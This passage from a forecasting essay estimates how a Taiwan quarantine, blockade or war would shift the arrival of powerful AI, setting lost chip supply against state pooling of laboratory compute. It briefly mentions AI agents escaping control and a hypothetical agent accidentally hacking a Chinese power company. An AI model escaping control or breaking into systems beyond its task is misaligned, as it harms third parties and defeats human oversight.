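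In a war, a cyberattack would probably change leaders' minds about AI the fastest. If Chinese agents shut down American ports or hospitals in the first weeks of a blockade, the president would want to know who had the better model and how soon a stronger one would be ready.

### Why a war might not lead to an AI programme

Leaders might decide that a new model would arrive too late. If it takes a year to prepare and train, the model would be of no use in a three-month quarantine and of little use in most blockades. Existing models could already do much of the work the armed forces want from AI, such as sorting intelligence, planning supplies and finding weaknesses in software.

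Officials would also give munitions more attention than frontier AI. In war games that CSIS ran before 2023, the United States used up its long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week of a war over Taiwan. *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (The National, 2026) reported that the Iran war has since strained stocks of interceptor missiles. The Pentagon's most visible new AI project also concerns weapons. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Drones need small models that run on board, and a larger frontier model would not help them much.

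In a long war, the need for missiles is less likely to keep a government from directing AI, because a rich country can do several things at once. Aschenbrenner points out that the B-29 bomber cost the United States more than the atomic bomb, and the government paid for both at the same time. Missiles and AI models also need different factories and engineers.

It is harder to know whether leaders would see frontier AI as decisive. The scenario in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, where war comes before either government takes AGI seriously, looked more plausible early in 2026 than it does now. On 20 November, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" ("SI", for super intelligence, is his preferred name for AI). However, he has so far concluded from this that the government should help the companies and keep out of their way.

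### Roosevelt's decision on the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for state direction of AI, but the United States began it before entering World War II. Albert Einstein's warning about an atomic bomb reached President Roosevelt in October 1939. Officials set up a committee, but it achieved little. Enrico Fermi, a leading physicist, received only $6,000 for his research, and the committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months in 1941.

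The British conclusion that an atomic bomb was feasible eventually persuaded Roosevelt's advisers. On 9 October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt approved a much larger research effort. He separately approved construction of the plants in June 1942. The Army then built towns for the project in under two years, and by the end of 1945 the project had cost about $2 billion.

Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb project in October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, though the attack made the money much easier to get. The United States was not yet fighting, but it was arming Britain, Europe had been at war for two years, and American scientists feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Roosevelt acted when a dangerous rival might get a weapon that his advisers now believed would work. A Taiwan war would make China such a rival, but the president would also need advisers who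 believed that a particular AI project could succeed in time.

Private companies could not have built the atomic bomb on their own because it had no civilian customers, whereas AI companies have customers and already spend more than a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* cites Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each peaked at 0.4% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year today. Worldwide spending on AI infrastructure is approaching ten times that. A government would therefore direct frontier AI only to get something this spending hasn't provided, such as secrecy or a single project that uses several companies' chips.

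### The Korean War

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and Congress passed the DPA 11 weeks later. American defence spending rose from about $14 billion in fiscal year 1950 to about $53 billion in 1953. In October 1950 President Truman approved roughly $1.4 billion for new plants to make uranium and plutonium, and another expansion followed in 1952. The American stockpile grew from about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 to nearly 1,200 in 1953.

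Most of those weapons had no use in Korea. Truman's government built them because it saw the invasion as a sign of what the Soviet Union might do next. A limited war over Taiwan could alarm the US government in the same way and lead it to start a large AI programme for a later contest with China. The programme could continue after the fighting ended.

The Korean War enlarged a nuclear programme that the US government already controlled. The Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency, had owned the country's nuclear plants since 1947. In January 1950, five months before the war began, Truman had also ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, because the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the previous August. The war is good evidence that a frightened government will spend far more on a strategic technology, but weaker evidence that it would take over one that private companies are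 already developing.

The new plutonium plant is closer to what might happen with AI. The chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran it under contract at the government's request. The government chose the product and the site, while DuPont kept its own managers and the rest of its business. A laboratory could train a model for the government on similar terms, and this would count as state direction if the contract took up most of the laboratory's research compute.

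### The Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. Trump has since used the DPA for weapons and fuel:

| War | Measure | Date | Time from the start of the war | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | DPA becomes law | September 1950 | 2.5 months | None fixed for the whole act |
| Korea | More uranium and plutonium plants | October 1950 | Under 4 months | About $1.4 billion |
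| Iran | DPA memorandum on munitions | 11 June 2026 | 3.5 months | None reported |
| Iran | DPA memorandum on petroleum | 22 October 2026 | Nearly 8 months | None reported |

The munitions memorandum let the Pentagon seek voluntary agreements with industry. The Jerusalem Post names rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems as the parts in shortest supply. The October memorandum made funding possible for oil production, refining, pipelines and fuel storage, but it named no projects. According to Reuters, Vice-President J.D. Vance had said a week earlier that the administration would use the DPA to expand a Texas refinery owned by Delek. The $1 billion of DPA money for energy projects predates the war.

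News reports on the two memoranda do not mention AI companies or AI chips. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic within days of the first strikes on Iran, but the threat concerned the use of an existing model, not the development of a new one.

Both memoranda came after a three-month quarantine would have ended, even though the DPA had existed for 75 years and officials knew well how to use it for weapons. The petroleum memorandum came 12 days before the midterm elections, when fuel prices were high. In an unpopular war, a president may use his emergency powers first on whatever voters notice most, and few voters would notice a shortage of AI chips.

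The Iran war is a weak guide to Taiwan for other reasons too. TSMC kept increasing its output during the war, so the government never had to decide who should get scarce AI chips. A blockade that stopped 97% of new chips would make that decision hard to avoid, and officials who allocated chips among laboratories would partly be choosing which models get trained. Unlike Iran, China is also a competitor in frontier AI, and the main one.

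A crash in AI investment could also give the US government influence over frontier AI. If a leading laboratory ran out of money during a blockade, the government might rescue it to keep its researchers together, and could set conditions in return. When the government rescued General Motors in 2009, it took about 60% of the shares and replaced the chief executive, but left most decisions about cars to the managers.

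### Washington's position in late 2026

The Trump administration relies on voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, executives of leading companies signed a White House accord that lets independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended. They also promised to try to stop their AI from breaking into other systems. The accord gives the government no say over what the companies train.

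Five days later, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). It has 120 days, until around the start of February, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's proper role. Under its charter, it is also supposed to find ways to improve the government's response to hacks under existing legal authority, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

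The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Its task is narrower: to coordinate the department's legal cases and protect American AI from foreign misuse, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche said at the time that AI development would "continue to be powered by American innovators".

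The Super Intelligence Force could become the core of a wartime programme, because it already connects the president, the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. But it has no known budget for training models and no authority over the laboratories. Having it in place before a war might save the president a few weeks.

Trump has refused to slow AI down. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that he called warnings about it a "hoax" and said at the November summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it. After the summit he told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not to ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Investors would probably fear similar losses from a government takeover of the leading laboratories.

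The president's position can change quickly. Cybernews reported that on 29 September he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. By 20 November he was announcing "joint guardrails" with Xi. A wartime forecast therefore shouldn't rely too heavily on his peacetime statements, in either direction.

### The dialogue with China

At their September meeting in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about the technology. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The shared concerns include hacking, biological weapons and agents that escape control. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

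In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said both presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported.

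A war would almost certainly end the dialogue, and a blockade probably would too. Beijing has broken off talks with the United States over much smaller disputes about Taiwan. It cancelled or suspended eight sets of talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taipei in August 2022. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

The incident channel has a better chance of surviving because it would be most useful in a crisis. If an American agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company during a blockade, Beijing would have little reason to believe it was an accident unless someone explained quickly. But the channel is useful only if both sides answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

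Losing the US-China dialogue would remove only a small obstacle to governments directing AI development, because nothing in it limits what either country may train. The larger effect would be to make it harder for each government to interpret the other's actions. If American officials saw China gathering its best researchers and chips into one project and had nobody to ask about it, they might well start a project of their own.

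Beijing could start directing frontier AI before Washington does. It has much broader legal powers over companies, and if it starts the conflict, it knows the date and can prepare an AI programme beforehand. State direction is therefore more likely in China than in the United States, with or without a war. But Chinese direction would have less effect on when powerful AI arrives than American direction would, since China has only about a seventh as much compute as the United States.

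### The laboratories' calls to slow down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace the development of new models, partly because people might lose control of them. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. Trump blamed "negative forces" for such concerns.

These calls would lose most of their force in a war with China. A laboratory that slowed down alone would risk looking disloyal, and the government would be unlikely to defend an agreement among American companies to hold back. The chip shortage would already be limiting hardware growth, making a deliberate slowdown look less necessary. Researchers might still refuse to work on a military programme, but judging by the Manhattan Project, few would leave. Almost all of Joseph Rotblat's colleagues stayed when he left in late 1944, after it became clear that Germany was not close to a bomb.

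If an accident involving an AI model caused serious damage during a war, Congress might instead force the laboratories to stop some of their work. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, has already called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A forced stop would also be state control, but the estimate below excludes it because it covers only programmes meant to build stronger AI.

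### The added probability of state direction

The peacetime estimate of 10% over two years allows for a major AI accident, a sudden Chinese advance or a change of mind in the White House. It can't be much lower because officials already treat AI as a national security issue, and it shouldn't be much higher while the president opposes controls and the companies are willing to sell the armed forces most of what they ask for.

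A conflict adds to this only if it lasts long enough for a programme to start and if leaders then choose to direct the laboratories:

added probability = (1 − peacetime chance) × chance it lasts long enough × chance leaders choose direction

For a year-long blockade, this gives 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 12.6 percentage points. The ranges in the table come from varying the chance that leaders choose to direct frontier AI.

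| Scenario | Chance it lasts long enough | Chance leaders choose direction | Points added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, 3 months | 30% | 10% (5–20%) | 3 (1–5) | 13% |
| Blockade, 1 year | 70% | 20% (10–35%) | 13 (6–22) | 23% |
| War, 3 years | 90% | 35% (20–55%) | 28 (16–45) | 38% |

Most quarantines would end before the government had agreed on a plan, although a frightened administration might carry on with one afterwards, as Truman's did with nuclear weapons. The 35% estimate for a long war is a compromise between two precedents. The state paid for huge technical programmes in the 1940s and 1950s, but it left AI development to the companies during the Iran war. The estimate also takes into account the chip shortage, which neither the Korean War nor the Iran war produced.

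The result also depends on the peacetime chance of state direction. Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's forecast might put that chance at 60%. A long war would then add only 13 points, because state direction would probably have come anyway. A war or quarantine could also distract officials who might otherwise have started an AI programme. If this distraction lowered the peacetime chance from 10% to 7% during a quarantine, the quarantine's net effect would be about zero.

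All these figures apply to a conflict that begins in the next year or so. If one began in 2030, there would be a different president and stronger models, and the US government would have had several more years to decide whether to trust private companies with those models.

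## Setting the gain against the loss

A state project that combined the chips of the five leading American AI laboratories would gain about as much as a one-year outage takes away. But a conflict would make such a project only somewhat more likely, so on average a blockade would still delay powerful AI by about 7 to 16 months, and a war that destroyed the fabs would delay it by two to four years. In a short quarantine, the gain and the loss nearly cancel.

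### What pooling would add

Pooling compute is the most useful thing a state could do for AI while new chips are scarce, because it uses chips that already exist. Its value depends on how evenly those chips are divided among the laboratories. If one company had nearly all the compute, adding the others' would change little.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five laboratories used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI.

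| Laboratory | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

Together they had 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. The estimates have wide ranges, but the factor varies less, because a higher figure for the leader also raises the total. The factor is 3.0 if OpenAI was at the top of its range, and 2.8 if Google DeepMind was at the top of its range, which would make it the leader. Epoch AI points out that the figure for Anthropic is based mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, but even the low end of Anthropic's range gives a factor of 3.3.

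A larger stock of chips puts a project further along its normal growth path:

gain in years = ln(pooling factor) / ln(g)

With compute growing 3.3 times a year, tripling a project's compute is equivalent to ln(3) / ln(3.3) = 0.92 years of growth. The table below applies the formula to different pools of compute. It assumes half of all compute goes to research, as roughly half did at OpenAI in 2025.

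| What the project gets | Research compute, compared with OpenAI's | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI | 1.9 times | 0.5 years |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 2.6 times | 0.8 years |
| All five laboratories | 3.5 times | 1.0 years |
| All five, serving no customers | 7 times | 1.6 years |
| Everything the five largest cloud owners have | 8 times | 1.8 years |

The first pool is the easiest to use because most of its chips come from Nvidia. Google DeepMind relies on Google's TPUs, and Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably account for about half the power Anthropic's fleet draws. Counting compute in H100-equivalents leaves out these differences. A merged project would have to adapt its software to each kind of chip before it could move work freely between them. Anthropic's engineers would know how to do this because the company already uses all three kinds, but the work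 would still take time.

The last pool is an upper limit. It is the 71% of the world's AI compute held by the five largest cloud owners, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A government that took all of it would shut down most commercial AI and the systems that choose advertisements and videos. A tripling is a reasonable working figure for a project that merges the five laboratories but keeps serving some customers.

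The factor will change as the laboratories grow at different speeds. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would make them about equal. Pooling is worth more when compute is spread more evenly among the laboratories. But if two equal companies ended up with nearly all the compute, merging them would only double the compute each had, for a gain of 0.6 years.

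A merger would also let the laboratories share their methods. At present each one repeats experiments that its rivals have already done in secret. If sharing made training 50% more efficient, and methods normally improve threefold a year, the project would gain about two months:

ln(1.5) / ln(3.3 × 3) = 0.18 years

The laboratories could get some of this through a voluntary agreement, without state direction. A single project might also drop ideas that one of five separate teams would have pursued.

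### Customers, money and power

A state could give research priority over paying customers and replace the lost revenue with a government contract. In the table, dropping all customers raises the gain from 1.0 to 1.6 years. The state deserves credit only for the part of that increase the companies wouldn't have made on their own during the shortage.

It could also send the project every new chip that still reaches the United States. The five laboratories had about 38% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If they would normally get the same share of new chips and the project now gets all of them, its stock grows by 31% instead of 12% over a year in which 10% of production survives. That is worth about seven weeks of growth. If only 3% of production survives, the gain is about two weeks.

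Money, electricity and permits would help even less at first. In peacetime, a government could speed up AI by paying for data centres and connecting them to the grid quickly. With Taiwan's chip supply cut off, many data centres under construction would have no chips to install, and electricity would no longer be the limit. Some chips would still be waiting for a building with power, and faster permits could put them to work a few months early.

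Public money matters more for building fabs and packaging plants. But the six-year recovery estimated earlier assumes that governments prioritize AI chips from the first month, so that estimate already includes this help.

### What a state project would cost

Moving several laboratories into one secure project would interrupt their work. Researchers would need security clearances, and a top-secret clearance often takes more than six months. Some could start on temporary clearances, but others would have to wait or work on less sensitive tasks. Managers would also have to decide whose code, chips and plans the project would use.

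Secrecy also slows people already working on a project. Richard Feynman, who led a computing group at Los Alamos, recalled that his technicians solved three problems in nine months before anyone told them what the calculations were for. After he got permission to explain, they worked out better procedures and solved nine problems in three months. His recollection isn't enough to estimate how much secrecy would slow an AI laboratory, but AI research also depends on people noticing that a result in one project matters for another.

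Many researchers at American laboratories come from abroad, including from China, and a war with China would make it hard for them to get clearances. In 1950, the year the Korean War began, the United States withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. But the government can be more flexible when it needs someone. Enrico Fermi worked on the atomic bomb for years before he became an American citizen in 1944.

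If a project lost 30% of its researchers to failed clearances or resignations, its research effort would fall by 16 to 18%. This assumes, as in the earlier illustration, that labour and compute are equally important to research, and it holds for any elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and 2. Research effort falls by less than 30% because the remaining researchers have more compute each. A merged project would also start with several laboratories' staff, so it could lose a third of them and still have more researchers than any one company had before. The departures would hurt most where only a few people understood how a system worked. Many researchers also hold shares in their companies, and more of them could leave if a takeover made those shares worthless.

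The armed forces would want part of the compute for intelligence, logistics and cyber operations. If they took a fifth, a tripling of compute would shrink to a factor of 2.4. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* also predicts attacks on data centres. Putting the work at fewer sites would make those attacks more damaging, and they could cancel much of the gain.

These costs can use up the whole benefit. If methods improve threefold a year, a tripling of compute is worth only 5.8 months, while a month of lost work still costs a month. Take these assumptions:

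| Step | Gain remaining |
|---|---|
| Compute triples | 5.8 months |
| The armed forces take a fifth | 4.6 months |
| The merger halves the pace of work for six months | 1.6 months |
| Methods then improve 20% more slowly | Falls by 1.1 months a year |

After about a year and a half, this project would be behind where the separate companies would have been with the same chips. A well-run project that left the laboratories in their own buildings, under contract, could avoid much of this loss. The scenario estimates below leave the loss out, so they make pooling look better than it probably would be.

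### The two effects in the same unit

An outage and a merger both change the number of chips available to the leading project, so both can be measured in years of normal growth. If compute grows 3.3 times a year and 10% of production survives, the delay formula gives:

| Length of the outage | Delay | Delay minus the gain from a tripling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2 years | −0.7 years |
| 1 year | 0.9 years | 0 |
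| 2 years | 1.8 years | 0.9 years |
| 3 years | 2.7 years | 1.8 years |

A project that triples its compute by pooling therefore makes up for an outage of about a year. Without the outage, the leading laboratory would have 3.3 times its old compute after one year. With the outage, it would have 1.1 times, which pooling would raise to 3.4 times.

This assumes that the government is certain to create the project in a war and would not have done so in peacetime. The gain should be multiplied by how much the war raises the probability of the project. If a war raises it by 30 percentage points, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.92, or about 0.3 years. This is an average over futures in which the war leads to a merger that gains 0.9 years and futures in which it changes nothing.

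### The three scenarios

The earlier delay estimates for the three scenarios use the more recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year and include the time to restart or replace the fabs. At that rate, a tripling equals 14.4 months of growth. The chances below are the percentage points that each conflict adds to the probability of state direction. Using them as the chances of pooling is generous, because a government could direct one laboratory without merging it with the others.

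| Scenario | Delay from lost chips | Net change if the conflict leads to pooling | Chance that it does | Average net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 0.8 months | 13.6 months earlier | 3% | 0.4 months later |
| Blockade | 18 months | 3.6 months later | 13% | 16 months later |
| War | 56 months | 42 months later | 28% | 52 months later |

If methods keep improving at full speed, a tripling is worth 6.5 months, and the average net delays are 0.2, 7 and 23 months. The true values probably lie between the two sets, because fewer chips would somewhat slow the search for better methods.

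On average, a quarantine barely changes when AI arrives, but that average combines very different outcomes. In 97 cases out of 100, the quarantine causes a delay of a few weeks or no noticeable delay. In the other three, it frightens Washington into a merger that survives the crisis, and AI arrives about a year earlier.

The uncertainty about state direction hardly matters for the war estimate. The earlier range of 16 to 45 points puts the expected gain between 2 and 6.5 months, which is small next to a delay of 56 months. Better evidence on how long the fabs would take to replace would therefore improve the estimate more than better evidence on what a president would do.

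### Which assumptions change the sign

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the longest outage that a tripling could cancel if the project were certain to happen. In the starting case, growth is 3.3 times a year and 10% of production survives.

| Change | Longest outage that pooling cancels |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years |
| Compute grows 2.5 times a year | 1.3 years |
| Compute grows 1.5 times a year | 3.0 years |
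| 3% of production survives | 0.9 years |
| 30% of production survives | 1.2 years |
| Pooling only doubles compute | 0.6 years |
| Pooling raises research compute sevenfold | 1.8 years |
| Methods improve at half speed during the outage | 0.7 years |
| Methods stay at full speed, but the merger costs three months | 0.5 years |

How much production survives makes little difference within this range, but the growth rate matters far more. If a spending slowdown had already cut growth to 1.5 times a year before the conflict, a tripling would equal 2.7 years of growth, and a merger could make up for a three-year stoppage. It couldn't make up for the destruction of the fabs, which would cause a delay of about 4.2 years at that growth rate.

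If algorithms keep improving at full speed, the gain and the loss shrink by the same proportion, so the break-even point stays at one year. The break-even point moves only when something affects the gain or the loss alone. An outage that slows algorithmic progress adds to the loss. A merger that wastes three months reduces the gain, and that delay matters more when algorithms are improving quickly.

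Accounting for the probability of a merger makes it much harder for the gain to outweigh the loss. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, a quarantine would bring AI forward on average if it raised the chance of a tripling in research compute by more than about 6 percentage points. The estimate above is 3 points, with a range of 1 to 5. If the merger raised research compute sevenfold, 3 points would be enough. A year-long blockade would delay AI on average even if a tripling were certain, and a sevenfold increase would need a probability of about 71% to offset the delay. After a war that destroyed the fabs, even a certain sevenfold increase would recover less than half of the delay.

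The timing of the conflict can also determine whether it delays AI or speeds it up. Pooling helps as soon as the chips change hands, whereas the loss builds up month by month. If compute would have grown 3.3 times a year in peacetime, then six months into an outage the leading laboratory would have a little under 60% of the compute it would otherwise have had. A project that had already tripled its compute by pooling would be more than five months ahead of its peacetime path. So if powerful AI was less than a year away when the conflict began, a fast merger could bring it forward, even in a long war. The government would have to act within weeks, though, and no American emergency programme discussed earlier started that quickly. If AGI is not expected until the 2030s, this case does not apply to a conflict that starts soon.

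### What others have estimated

The Manifold market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* covers almost exactly this question. In late 2025 it showed an 18% chance of shorter timelines, but this is weak evidence because the market had apparently attracted only about 15 traders and 627 units of play money. Traders also have little reason to correct a bad price, since the market runs until 2070 and they get their stakes back if there is no war.

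The market's creator plans to judge the result by a forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting site, of when the first AGI will arrive. If the war comes after AGI, the creator will need a different measure. The forecast could also move for reasons unrelated to the war, such as a new model released the same month. One commenter notes that nobody can observe what would have happened without the war. Another expects a war to be too short for military research to outweigh the disruption to chip supply.

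Even so, 18% could be reasonable. It is the chance that timelines shorten by any amount, and the market sets no minimum severity for the war. If a third of wars interrupted chip supplies for less than a year, and 28% of those led to a merger that would not otherwise have happened, timelines would shorten in about 9% of wars. Traders who expected a larger pool or a quicker restart could reasonably choose a higher figure. The 18% is also compatible with a large average delay, because the other 82% of outcomes could include delays of several years.

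The simulation in *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* includes both effects. The invasion cuts the flow of new compute to American companies by a factor of 12 to 18, and the government gives the leading company its rivals' chips, which multiplies its compute by 2.5. That is close to the factor of 2.6 for the three largest real laboratories. In one version, with an invasion in November 2026, a Chinese company catches up with the American one 33 months after the simulation begins if there is no American merger, and after 41 months if there is one. This eight-month delay is close to the nine months the formula gives for a factor of 2.5, but the simulation's Chinese company also merges with its rivals, so the two numbers measure different things. The post assumes the American merger is instant and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

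Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made a more careful allowance for war in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and multiply the probabilities of ten steps toward it. One of the steps is that no war derails progress. They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would push AGI past the deadline at 75%:

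chance of no derailment by war = 1 − 0.40 × 0.75 = 70%

A 40% chance over 19 years is about 2.7% a year, somewhat below the illustrative 4% used earlier for any conflict that interrupts chip supplies. Removing the war step would raise the paper's very low total only slightly, from 0.4% to about 0.6%.

Their 75% is the chance of missing a deadline, not the length of a delay. Suppose AGI was equally likely to arrive at any time in the ten years before the deadline. A war just before that period that delayed AGI by three years would push 30% of arrivals past the deadline. To reach 75%, the delay would have to be seven and a half years, or nearly all arrivals would have to fall in the last four years with a three-year delay. In the online discussion of the paper, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that losing TSMC would probably delay AGI by a handful of years, and that a delay of a few years might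 have an even chance of pushing a late arrival past 2043.

One reader objected that the method counts only the harm a war does. A great-power conflict could also make AGI by 2043 more likely, and none of the ten steps clearly allows for that. When asked for a number, the reader guessed a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would have this effect, with a higher chance if the war began by 2030 and almost none if it began in 2041. Those differences make sense if the gain comes from a programme that takes years to produce results, such as building new fabs. Pooling explains them less well, because a merger helps most when AGI is already near.

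Another reader proposed adding events that could put AGI back on track, and gave 5% each to an international race, a scientific breakthrough made by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. This raised the total probability from 0.4% to about 14%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called including such events very reasonable. But a race can bring AGI by 2043 only if it saves at least as much time as AGI would otherwise be late. A merger that saves about one year would help in futures that would otherwise miss 2043 by months, and most futures in their model miss it by much more. The 5% for an international race is therefore too high if pooling is all the race provides.

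The same reader thought 30% was too much to subtract for war, because a world that had greatly expanded chip production would depend less on Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that they might have relied too much on today's distribution of fabs. This criticism applies to any estimate for the late 2030s, including one based on the 3% of AI chips that could be made outside Taiwan in 2026.

### Common errors

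Many estimates confuse the stock of chips with yearly production. They take Taiwan's reported 90% share of advanced chip production to mean that a war would cut the world's AI compute by 90%. This gives a delay of almost two years on the first day, when every data centre is still running. The mistake is easy to spot because the estimated delay is the same for a three-month outage as for a three-year one. The opposite mistake is to treat pooling as a new supply of chips. If the world's total compute rises when two laboratories merge, the calculation has counted some chips twice.

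An estimate can also easily credit the war with a project that would have happened anyway. If the peacetime chance of state direction is 60%, as someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner might think, a long war raises it to about 73%. Multiplying the full 73% by 14.4 months gives an expected gain of 10.5 months, but the war added only 13 percentage points, which are worth 1.8 months. Estimates make this mistake when they leave out the peacetime chance or don't subtract it.

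Counting the same delay twice is harder to notice, because each figure looks reasonable on its own. For the blockade, the hardware delay is 18 months and the delay in effective compute is 8 months. Both measure the same loss, so adding them to get 26 months is wrong. Gains can also be counted twice. Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, so a list of everything SpaceXAI owns and everything Anthropic uses will include those chips twice.

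As a rough check, an outage can't set compute back by more than its own length if chips don't break down and growth returns to its old path. If a one-year stoppage seems to set compute back two years, something else must explain the extra year, such as a slow restart or damaged fabs.

Treating a one-time gain as lasting growth does more than any other error to make a war look harmless. A merger triples the project's compute once. The next year there are no rivals left to absorb, so growth depends on new chips again. A calculation that triples compute every year gives a 27-fold increase over a three-year war, worth 2.8 years of normal growth. This appears to cancel the 2.7-year delay from a three-year outage, but the merger actually offsets only 0.9 years of it.
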